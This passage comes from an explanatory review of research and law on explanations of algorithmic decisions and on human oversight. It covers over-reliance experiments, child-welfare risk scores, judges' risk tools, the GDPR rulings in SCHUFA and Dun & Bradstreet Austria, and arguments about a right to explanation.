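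Participants had both explanations and feedback, and person and model together did better than either alone, as Berger and colleagues would expect. But they did equally well when a confidence score replaced the explanation. Good results from people who have both explanations and feedback therefore do not prove that the explanations contributed.

The ordinary-language explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong either. Deliberately false explanations can also be more persuasive than honest ones.

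### The cost of checking

For several years, researchers usually concluded from such experiments that explanations either fail to reduce over-reliance or make it worse. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that the effect depends on how much work it takes to check the advice.

Someone who receives advice can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting it takes no effort, but in many experiments checking it takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage has to read the passage to check the AI's answer, so reading the AI's written argument too saves no time. If an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task, more people would probably check, and fewer would accept wrong advice.

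To test this, Vasconcelos and her co-authors used mazes, because they could control how difficult the task was. Participants had to say which of four exits a path from the start would reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the AI's route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

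The first study had 340 participants. In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares and medium ones of 25 by 25, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Following the highlighted route through a large maze is much quicker than solving the maze.

In the second study, the researchers wrote out the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze. People accepted wrong advice more often with the list than with the highlighted route, and about as often as people who received no explanation. This is also evidence against the idea that people trust advice more merely because it comes with an explanation, since the list did not increase over-reliance.

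One further study made mistakes more obvious by turning the route blue after it passed through a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, with or without the highlighted route. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, and that organisations can influence it.

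The theory is persuasive, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. A route through a maze proves that the exit is correct, and any mistake in it is visible on the screen. The explanations reduced over-reliance by giving people a reason they could check. The researchers also drew the routes themselves, so a participant who followed one learned whether the answer was right but nothing about how a real model worked.

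Most feature attributions do not make an output as easy to check as the highlighted route does. In the Pryor claim, the caseworker had the list but still had to ask for payslips. An explanation that linked to the payslip and showed the 65p calculation would be closer to the highlighted route, because the caseworker could spot a wrong figure in seconds.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

An organisation can also change when people see the advice. Someone who sees a recommendation first may start from it and look only for reasons to agree. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a test of three *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think at the moment of decision.

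Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar, choosing each time from a list of about ten items. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. For others, the researchers did one of three things:

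- they asked for a decision first, then showed the AI's suggestion and let the person change the answer;
- they made the person wait 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- they showed the suggestion only if the person clicked a button to see it.

A final group had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online, and the table gives the share of meals in which they picked the right ingredient to remove.

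| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Prompt to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation from the start followed the advice 64% of the time. Prompting people to think first reduced this to 48%, and the three prompts worked about equally well. But people without AI did far better than both groups on these meals. The wrong suggestions led people away from answers that many would have found alone, and the explanations did not prevent this.

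The prompts did not raise accuracy over all the meals, so people must have lost most of what they gained on the AI's mistakes by doing worse when it was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures in the table imply that people got roughly 72% of the other meals right with immediate advice and 67% with a prompt. Making people think first apparently made them more sceptical of good advice too. The prompts may still be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one, for example if following a wrong suggestion would stop someone's benefit and rejecting a right one would only delay a review.

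The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A manager who relied on staff preferences to choose a design could therefore easily choose one that led to worse performance.

In experiments that measure RAIR and RSR, participants also make a decision before seeing the AI's advice. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would accept wrong advice in an office where the recommendation is already on the screen when they open the case.

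### Changes in attention and belief

Explanations can also change what people think is important. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied this with an investment game in which participants decided whether to invest in borrowers who might not repay. One group decided unaided, a second saw a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and a third saw both the prediction and a LIME feature attribution. Participants had a financial incentive to decide well.

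According to Haag's summary, the explanations changed how people weighed the information about borrowers, which sometimes led them to follow incorrect predictions and do worse than people who saw the prediction alone. *Expl(AI)ned*, an earlier working paper from the same project, reports that people shifted their weighting towards the explanations they had seen and revised their beliefs unevenly. The researchers interpret this unevenness as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more credit to evidence that supports what one already thinks. On this interpretation, an investor who believes that older borrowers are reliable would take more notice of an explanation that gives weight to age than of one that gives it none.

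Wang and colleagues, cited by Haag, had proposed the opposite, that explanations could encourage people to drop a first impression and consider alternatives. Both effects are possible, and which one occurs probably depends on whether the explanation conflicts with the person's view strongly enough to make them stop and think.

Changed beliefs are more worrying than a single wrong decision because people may carry them over to later cases. An attribution shows what counted in the model, but readers can easily take it as evidence about the world. In the health-care case, if every explanation had accurately listed past costs as the top factor, staff might have picked up the model's mistake and come to think of expensive patients as the sickest ones.

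The same process could help if the model relies on a real pattern that people overlook. Berger and colleagues note that pointing people to a few relevant features, and showing how to use them, can improve their judgement. They also cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the joint performance of people and AI in a control task. People can learn when to doubt the advice from that kind of explanation, but usually not from an account of a single output.

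### From the laboratory to the office

The experiments with beer reviews, meals and mazes took between 13 and 20 minutes, and most participants earned a few dollars. Wrong answers did not affect anyone's housing or credit. Participants did not have to write down their reasons or defend them to an appeal body, so the experiments cannot show whether explanations help people do either.

Responsibility could change the results in either direction. The bonuses in the maze study suggest that people check more when the stakes are higher. But a caseworker who expects to be blamed for overruling the software and not for agreeing with it has a reason to agree. A backlog of claims also leaves less time for checking, and no participant in these experiments had one.

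Many of the participants were members of the public recruited online, who knew little about the subject beyond what was on the screen. Explanations may be more useful to professionals, who can compare them with their own knowledge, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in the pooled evidence. Experiments with professionals doing their own kind of work would test this better. Bauer and colleagues ran one, in which property experts estimated the listing prices of real German apartments.

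Researchers also choose cases with a known right answer, and often remove ambiguous ones, so that they can score the decisions. Real caseloads include many ambiguous cases, where an explanation might be most useful or most misleading.

The models in these experiments also made a mistake every few cases. Their error rates were 16% for the beer reviews, 20% for the mazes, 25% for the meals and 35% for the law school questions. Some systems in use make far fewer mistakes. If a model is wrong once in 200 cases, a caseworker who handles 20 a day will see about one mistake every two weeks, and may stop reading the explanations well before the first one appears.

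## What human oversight requires and how it works in practice

Many laws and policies let organisations use a model as long as a person supervises it. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check and override a system's output. A caseworker who stopped reading the explanations months ago because the model was nearly always right still has the authority to override it, but that authority alone does not ensure that she will catch its mistakes.

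### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- She has causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. An employee who can only watch does not have it, and neither does one whose objections nobody acts on.
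- She has epistemic access, or enough knowledge of her situation to notice a risk and know what would reduce it.
- She has self-control, so she can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- She has fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk, and she gives suitable weight to other people's interests in doing so.

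In the Pryor claim, the caseworker never asked whether the extra hours would last. She may have had no authority to wait for another month's payslips, or may not have known that she could. It may have been her fortieth claim of the day, or she may have cared more about clearing the queue than about getting the award right. An explanation of the score would not have fixed any of these problems.

Explanations can help an overseer only with epistemic access. For that, she needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what will happen if she does. She may also need to know about the law or the culture of the people concerned. An explanation of an output, such as the attribution list in the Pryor claim, helps her understand only what the system is doing.

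Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that can help or hinder oversight, and the conditions each one affects. They expect explanations and other ways of making a system understandable to improve only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, whereas training can help with all four. Accountability can have opposite effects. An overseer who expects to answer for her decisions may pay more attention, but if she has to file a report after every override and doesn't know how to explain her decision, she may let a wrong output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on design workshops, adds that interface designers cannot stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though they can make the work more motivating.

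The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not try to say how much of each is enough. Their definition therefore can't be used to certify a particular arrangement, but it can help identify what the arrangement lacks. They also argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. It follows that an overseer who lacks the necessary knowledge or power is not morally responsible for failing to reduce it, even if her job description includes that duty.

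### When the law counts a person as deciding

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every output, or by buying its scores from another company.

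The EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that lenders buy from outside agencies in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it described its method in general terms, kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to people with low scores almost every time. SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap in the law, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would not have counted as making a decision.

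Under the SCHUFA judgment, whether scoring counts as an automated decision depends on how much influence the score has, so the involvement of a bank employee does not settle the question. Attaching an explanation to the score would not settle it either if the bank still refused nearly everyone below the cutoff. The judgment is harder to apply when the score is one of several considerations, because "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold.

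The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour). The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying which cases count. The classification matters less than it did under Article 22, because organisations can now make most significant decisions without a person if they provide safeguards such as human review. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

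Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table matches them to the four conditions, following Sterz and colleagues.

| Ability required by Article 14 | Conditions it serves |
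|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| Intervene or stop it | Causal power, self-control |

Explanations are most relevant to the third ability. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list does not mention the system's inputs, which can matter just as much. A caseworker might interpret Pryor's 71% correctly without realising that the earnings figure behind it is 19 months old. The list also barely covers intentions. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

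These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, an EU bank that uses a credit score has to comply with Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment, but not with Article 14.

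### Green's criticism of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Of these, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

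The first flaw is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. Policies that require meaningful oversight often recommend explanations, which can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Green adds that checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Agencies adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its quality.

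The second flaw follows from the first. If a tool is too inaccurate or biased to use without an overseer, the case for using it depends on the overseer catching its errors. If the overseer can't, the policy makes a faulty tool look safe. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required warnings to accompany the scores and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if scores may only support sentences that judges would have passed anyway, there is no reason to use them.

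Oversight policies can also shift blame onto employees with little control over the system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's vendors blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to introduce it. Green thinks this shift of blame would be harmful even if oversight were reliable.

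Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, and that it is too early to dismiss human oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective. On their account, the Detroit officers could share responsibility with the people who chose the system, but nobody could shift all of it onto the officers. Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, but calls it an open empirical question by how much. He wants agencies to justify in writing both the use of an algorithm and the proposed form of oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and to get public approval before they use the algorithm. His argument is strongest against policies that assume oversight works without testing it. The best way to test it is to study systems in use.

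### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report of suspected abuse or neglect. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records, and recommends investigating ("screening in") or not investigating ("screening out"). The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more, the case is a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor can still override it.

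A technical fault provided a rare test of this arrangement. In the tool's first years, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could treat a family with a long history as having none. Most of the errors in the scores were small, but some were large enough to change whether a case was labelled mandatory. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding cases in which the workers had no choice or had seen no score.

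The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more of the cases that the model scored as high-risk. They also used their own judgment. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited and for 15% of the other families in that range, which is good evidence that the workers had chosen the right families.

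Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory and a smaller share, 57%, of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Most of the mistaken labels therefore still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since a lower score does not mean that a child is safe.

The screen showed neither an explanation nor the model's inputs. However, the workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong. Many had also learned to assess reports before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this information and experience helped, and wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

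The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. They may have avoided many of the scores' errors by forming their own view from the call and the records and giving the score limited weight. Among the cases that should have been mandatory, they screened in about the same share however low the displayed score was, which is consistent with independent judgement. If so, the workers' access to other evidence and the time to read it protected the families.

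De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation could have either helped or hurt. If it had listed "previous reports: 0", a worker who knew the family might have discovered the fault. But workers might also have taken the list as an adequate summary, stopped opening the records, and missed more families at risk.

### What the Allegheny workers knew about the model

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the same county. The tool had been in use for about five years, but most of these workers knew very little about how it worked. Their training had covered how to run it and view the score. The county published detailed documents about the model online but gave its workers little information, because it feared they would manipulate the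 inputs to get the score they wanted.

The workers therefore ran their own experiments. They bet on the next score. Some left a relative out of the calculation, ran the tool, put the relative back and compared the two scores, in effect producing a counterfactual explanation by hand. Their conclusions were often right, for example that earlier reports about a family raise the score. But they also believed that every additional person in a household raises it, when the model lowers it as the number of children goes up. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the inputs, and a screener compared using the tool to having religious faith.

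Much of the screeners' most useful knowledge was about the families. In one case, a high score seemed to result mainly from the father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had reported each other repeatedly during a dispute, and each report had pushed up the score. The screeners had also heard the details of the current allegation, while the model used only a broad category for it. So they could often override the score for good reasons without knowing how the model had calculated it.

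An explanation would still have helped screeners spot such cases. If the screen had shown that the father's record accounted for most of the score, any screener who knew he was in jail could have discounted it at once. One worker asked for a list of the three factors that had most influenced the score. Others wanted to remove a factor and see what the score would have been. A list of top factors is useful only to someone who knows more about the family than the list contains.

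The supervisors could override mandatory screen-ins but did not always feel free to do so. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they did it, and some workers believed there was an unspoken limit. Each override also required a written explanation, which the designers intended as a prompt to reflect. Workers found this tedious, and some said that any reply they received only explained why the score was right. Several admitted that they sometimes agreed with a score against their own judgement.

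Sterz and colleagues describe how a duty to explain overrides can produce this result. Although the workers had the formal power to override and much of the relevant knowledge, the arrangement gave them a reason to protect themselves. Better explanations might have helped a little by making overrides easier to defend, but changing how managers responded to them would have addressed the problem directly.

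Other research on the county suggests that the workers' independence was valuable. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that racial disparities were smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been if the tool had decided alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in the disparities in workers' decisions after the county introduced the tool. Both findings can hold because workers can correct some of the tool's disparities and still leave overall disparities the same as before its introduction.

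### Trials that vary access to a score

The Allegheny studies could not measure whether children were safer because of the tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they assigned 4,681 children to two groups, with children from the same family in the same group. The teams that decide whether to investigate could see the tool's score, from 1 to 20, for only one group. A team had about six members, who discussed each report until they all agreed.

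The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records. Their sample for health outcomes was the 3,431 children reported in the first year. Children in the group without scores had an average of 0.21 later hospital visits with an injury. The average was 0.06 lower in the group with scores, a reduction of 29%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 6% to 51% for this reduction, so the benefit could be small or very large. The researchers had not planned to limit the analysis to this sample, but they report similar results when they include all the children.

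The teams investigated about 30% of reports in both groups, so the improvement came from choosing different families. When they saw a score, they wrote more in their notes about all the children in the household, who had custody, and what was new in the latest call, which may explain the different choices. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left the teams more time for the current allegation, which was not an input to the model.

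The teams saw almost no explanation of the scores. The screen showed each child's score and the estimated probability of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. In their discussions, they appear to have used only the score. But they could look up nearly all the information behind it, and they knew which kinds of information the model included and left out. Their training used examples such as a caller clearly alleging sexual abuse of a child with no history, where the score would be low but state law requires an investigation.

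With this knowledge of the system as a whole, workers can tell when to look beyond the score. The Allegheny workers had less of it, and some did not know that the model used the type of allegation. The Colorado workers had also contributed to the tool's design, and managers did not monitor whether they used it. These differences fit the four conditions well, but nobody has compared the two counties directly, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

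The trial compared teams with and without a score, so it did not directly test whether the teams improved on the model. Grimon and Mills estimated this by simulating decisions based on the score alone. The teams appeared to do at least as well as the model would have done at its best, but the estimate is imprecise. Among children with high scores, the teams identified some who later came to little harm, so a rule that forced an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped. They also report that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations. This finding should be treated cautiously because only 3.6% of the children, about 170, were recorded as Black, and the county had no record of race for 29%.

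*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. But in Colorado, the score did not lead to more investigations or services for high-scoring children. The two trials suggest that a score can improve decisions in more than one way. They also weaken Green's claim that people cannot use algorithmic advice well, although they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce before adopting a tool.

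### Radiologists and judges

In hospitals, a radiologist can look at the same scan as the software. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American hospital that used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain.

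Only the department diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the tools' results into account. Its radiologists worked out how each result related to what they had seen, for instance by checking the scan again for something that could explain a disagreement. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not use the tools' results in their final judgements. All three groups had opaque tools and access to the images, so opacity alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. The lung cancer radiologists' method also took time, which a department with a long queue of scans may not have. This was a field study of three departments, so it cannot show whether patients got more accurate diagnoses.

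Judges have more power to override a model than almost any other user. Many American courts give them a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Some of the tools that produce these scores are easy to understand. The Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey courts adopted in 2017, calculates its scores from nine published factors, such as the defendant's age and any earlier failures to appear in court. A judge can therefore check the calculation by hand, and can also read the case file and hear from both lawyers. Judges can't check a COMPAS score this way because the company that sells the tool keeps the formula secret.

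Giving judges risk scores has reduced the number of people in jail much less than reformers hoped, or not at all, according to the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often overrode recommendations to release people, and that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, the racial gap grew for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. A randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, covered about 1,900 arrests and a single judge, and found that giving the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions.

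An override can be correct, because a judge may know something that the score leaves out. But this makes it hard to justify treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently unless the extra information also differs between them. A lack of explanation does not convincingly account for overrides, at least where the tool is a short list of points. Feedback and incentives seem more important. A judge may hear about it if someone she released commits a crime, but she never finds out whether someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble. She may also expect criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime, but none for detaining someone who would not have.

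### What field research has not tested

Early research found that organisations produced few explanations for decision-makers or the public. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. In most cases, the explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to find faults in the models. The survey is seven years old and is weak evidence of current practice, but it helps to explain why early field studies had so few explanations to examine.

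The more recent Colorado and Northampton trials do not fill this gap, because they varied whether people saw a score and did not vary any explanation of it. No published field trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given officials making real decisions about people the same score, some with an explanation and others without. The claim that explanations improve oversight in such work therefore still rests mainly on laboratory experiments, interviews and inference from studies of other questions.

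A county could run such a trial by randomly assigning families so that screeners see either the score alone or the score with the three inputs that most affected it, and then comparing later injuries, as Grimon and Mills did. It could also record how often screeners open the original records, to test the concern of De-Arteaga and her co-authors that workers might trust a summary and stop reading the data behind it.

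## What the affected person is owed

An official who doubts a risk score can often check the original records, but the affected person usually has only a letter. What the letter should contain depends on what that person needs it for.

### Five purposes of giving reasons

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. Its reasons could serve five purposes:

- Respect: reasons treat the applicant as somebody who can weigh them and disagree. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, point out that this matters even when nobody can appeal, as with the reasons a supreme court publishes.
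- Understanding: the applicant wants to make sense of what happened, even if she can do nothing about it.
- Planning: she needs to know what to change, and whether the same rule will still apply once she has changed it.
- Correcting errors: she needs to see the facts the bank used, in enough detail to spot a wrong one.
- Contesting: she may accept all the facts and still object to the decision. For that she needs to know what standard the bank applied and how it applied it.

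The same information rarely serves all five. "Your postcode lowered your score" lets her correct a wrong postcode, but it hardly helps her plan unless she can move house, and it doesn't justify counting postcodes. A polite but false reason may leave her feeling respected and yet make it harder for her to plan, correct errors or contest the decision.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, secret model to rate its teachers, and those who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from human bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

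She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a tolerable cost. Her argument takes these conditions in turn:

1. People have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. It consists of three abilities: to have a say in the rules, to adapt to the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
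2. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, benefit offices and the credit system. Those in charge may decide for bad reasons, and the people below them cannot walk away.
3. Opaque rules threaten the interest, because nobody can adapt to a rule or challenge its use without knowing what it is.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than mere evidence of a problem does.
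5. Organisations can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Her example for the fourth step is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skill jobs that required a personality test. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and could not tell from the word "red" whether they had grounds to complain. They would also need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

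Vredenburgh wants organisations to state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which she calls a normative explanation, and to say what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule. A normative explanation is a modest form of justification, since it has to give reasons but does not have to convince everyone. She does not ask organisations to explain how a model reached a particular output.

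She considers the problem that a simple explanation may be too crude to help, most people cannot use a detailed one, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. She proposes combining high-level descriptions of the rules with free access to experts, who would do what caseworkers and legal aid lawyers do now. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could. If a procedure is too complex to summarize without misleading people, she would rule it out for high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, but be more lenient where it distributes benefits such as job offers.

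This answer works well for faults in a rule but is less convincing for faults in a single file. An applicant could not learn from any general description of a bank's lending rules that the bank had confused her with another customer of the same name. She also has to see her own data.

Cordasco and Véliz, in the Journal of Business Ethics, object that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and the person can check it. They argue that demanding such explanations conflicts with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people discover the right criteria as they go. A theatre that had to defend every casting decision by criteria it could state and prove might start choosing actors by years of experience. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require explanations in particular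 settings. Their objection is much weaker for a benefit office, where the law has already fixed the criteria, so Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for public entitlements.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of the right as superfluous, impossible to satisfy or inferior to other means. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and would judge the systems by their outcomes. Outcome audits are valuable, but they don't help the individuals a system misjudges. If an audit finds that a lender wrongly refuses 2% of its 500,000 applicants, 10,000 people have grounds for complaint but don't know it.

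### When the law asks for an explanation

Explanations take time and effort, so the law does not require them for every decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) identifies three conditions that are usually present when the law does require one. First, the decision has affected somebody other than the person who made it. Second, knowing whether the decision was wrong has some value, for example because a court could reverse it or award compensation. Third, there is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur, such as an odd result or doubts about the decision-maker's integrity.

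The third condition is a problem for an affected person because she may need the explanation to discover an error. If she has to show grounds for suspicion first, she may never get the explanation. Some laws avoid this by requiring reasons for every refusal. Others give people a right to ask for reasons, which doesn't help people who don't ask.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the leading European case on what affected people can ask for, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that rates people's credit, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy.

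Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B, finding that CK could not tell from its answer how it had arrived at her score.

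D&B still sent her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, and CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum D&B should disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether D&B had told the truth.

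There was good reason to check, because the profile behind the refusal had rated CK unable to afford €10 a month, while the information D&B gave her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good. The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The right exists so that people can express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not use either. D&B could not excuse itself by saying that its calculations were too complex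 to explain.

The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation. But a company can usually choose among several true counterfactuals. If both income and address affected the outcome, D&B could tell CK that she would have passed with a higher income and leave out the address, which she might have had better grounds to challenge.

The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would put a trade secret at risk. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, reports that the Austrian rule has not been repealed but that authorities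 and courts must no longer apply it.

Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, questions whether an authority will have the expertise to assess a secret scoring method, and what a company must provide if its own developers cannot fully follow the model. Such a company may have only an approximate explanation. Since the court did not accept complexity as an excuse, a lender that chooses a model it cannot fully explain takes a legal risk.

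The judgment requires a faithful explanation. D&B had given CK a reassuring account that did not match the result, and the court held that the company had to explain how it arrived at the actual profile. Defenders of justifiability propose giving a persuasive argument that the refusal was correct, but such an argument would not satisfy this duty if the score had depended on something else.

The ruling does much less to require justification. It does not oblige D&B to show that its socio-demographic factors predict unpaid phone bills, or the operator to show that such a strict check is reasonable for a €10-a-month contract. Once CK knows which factors counted, she can raise both points herself. The GDPR gives her the right to contest the decision, but the judgment sets no standard for whether a credit decision is right or wrong.

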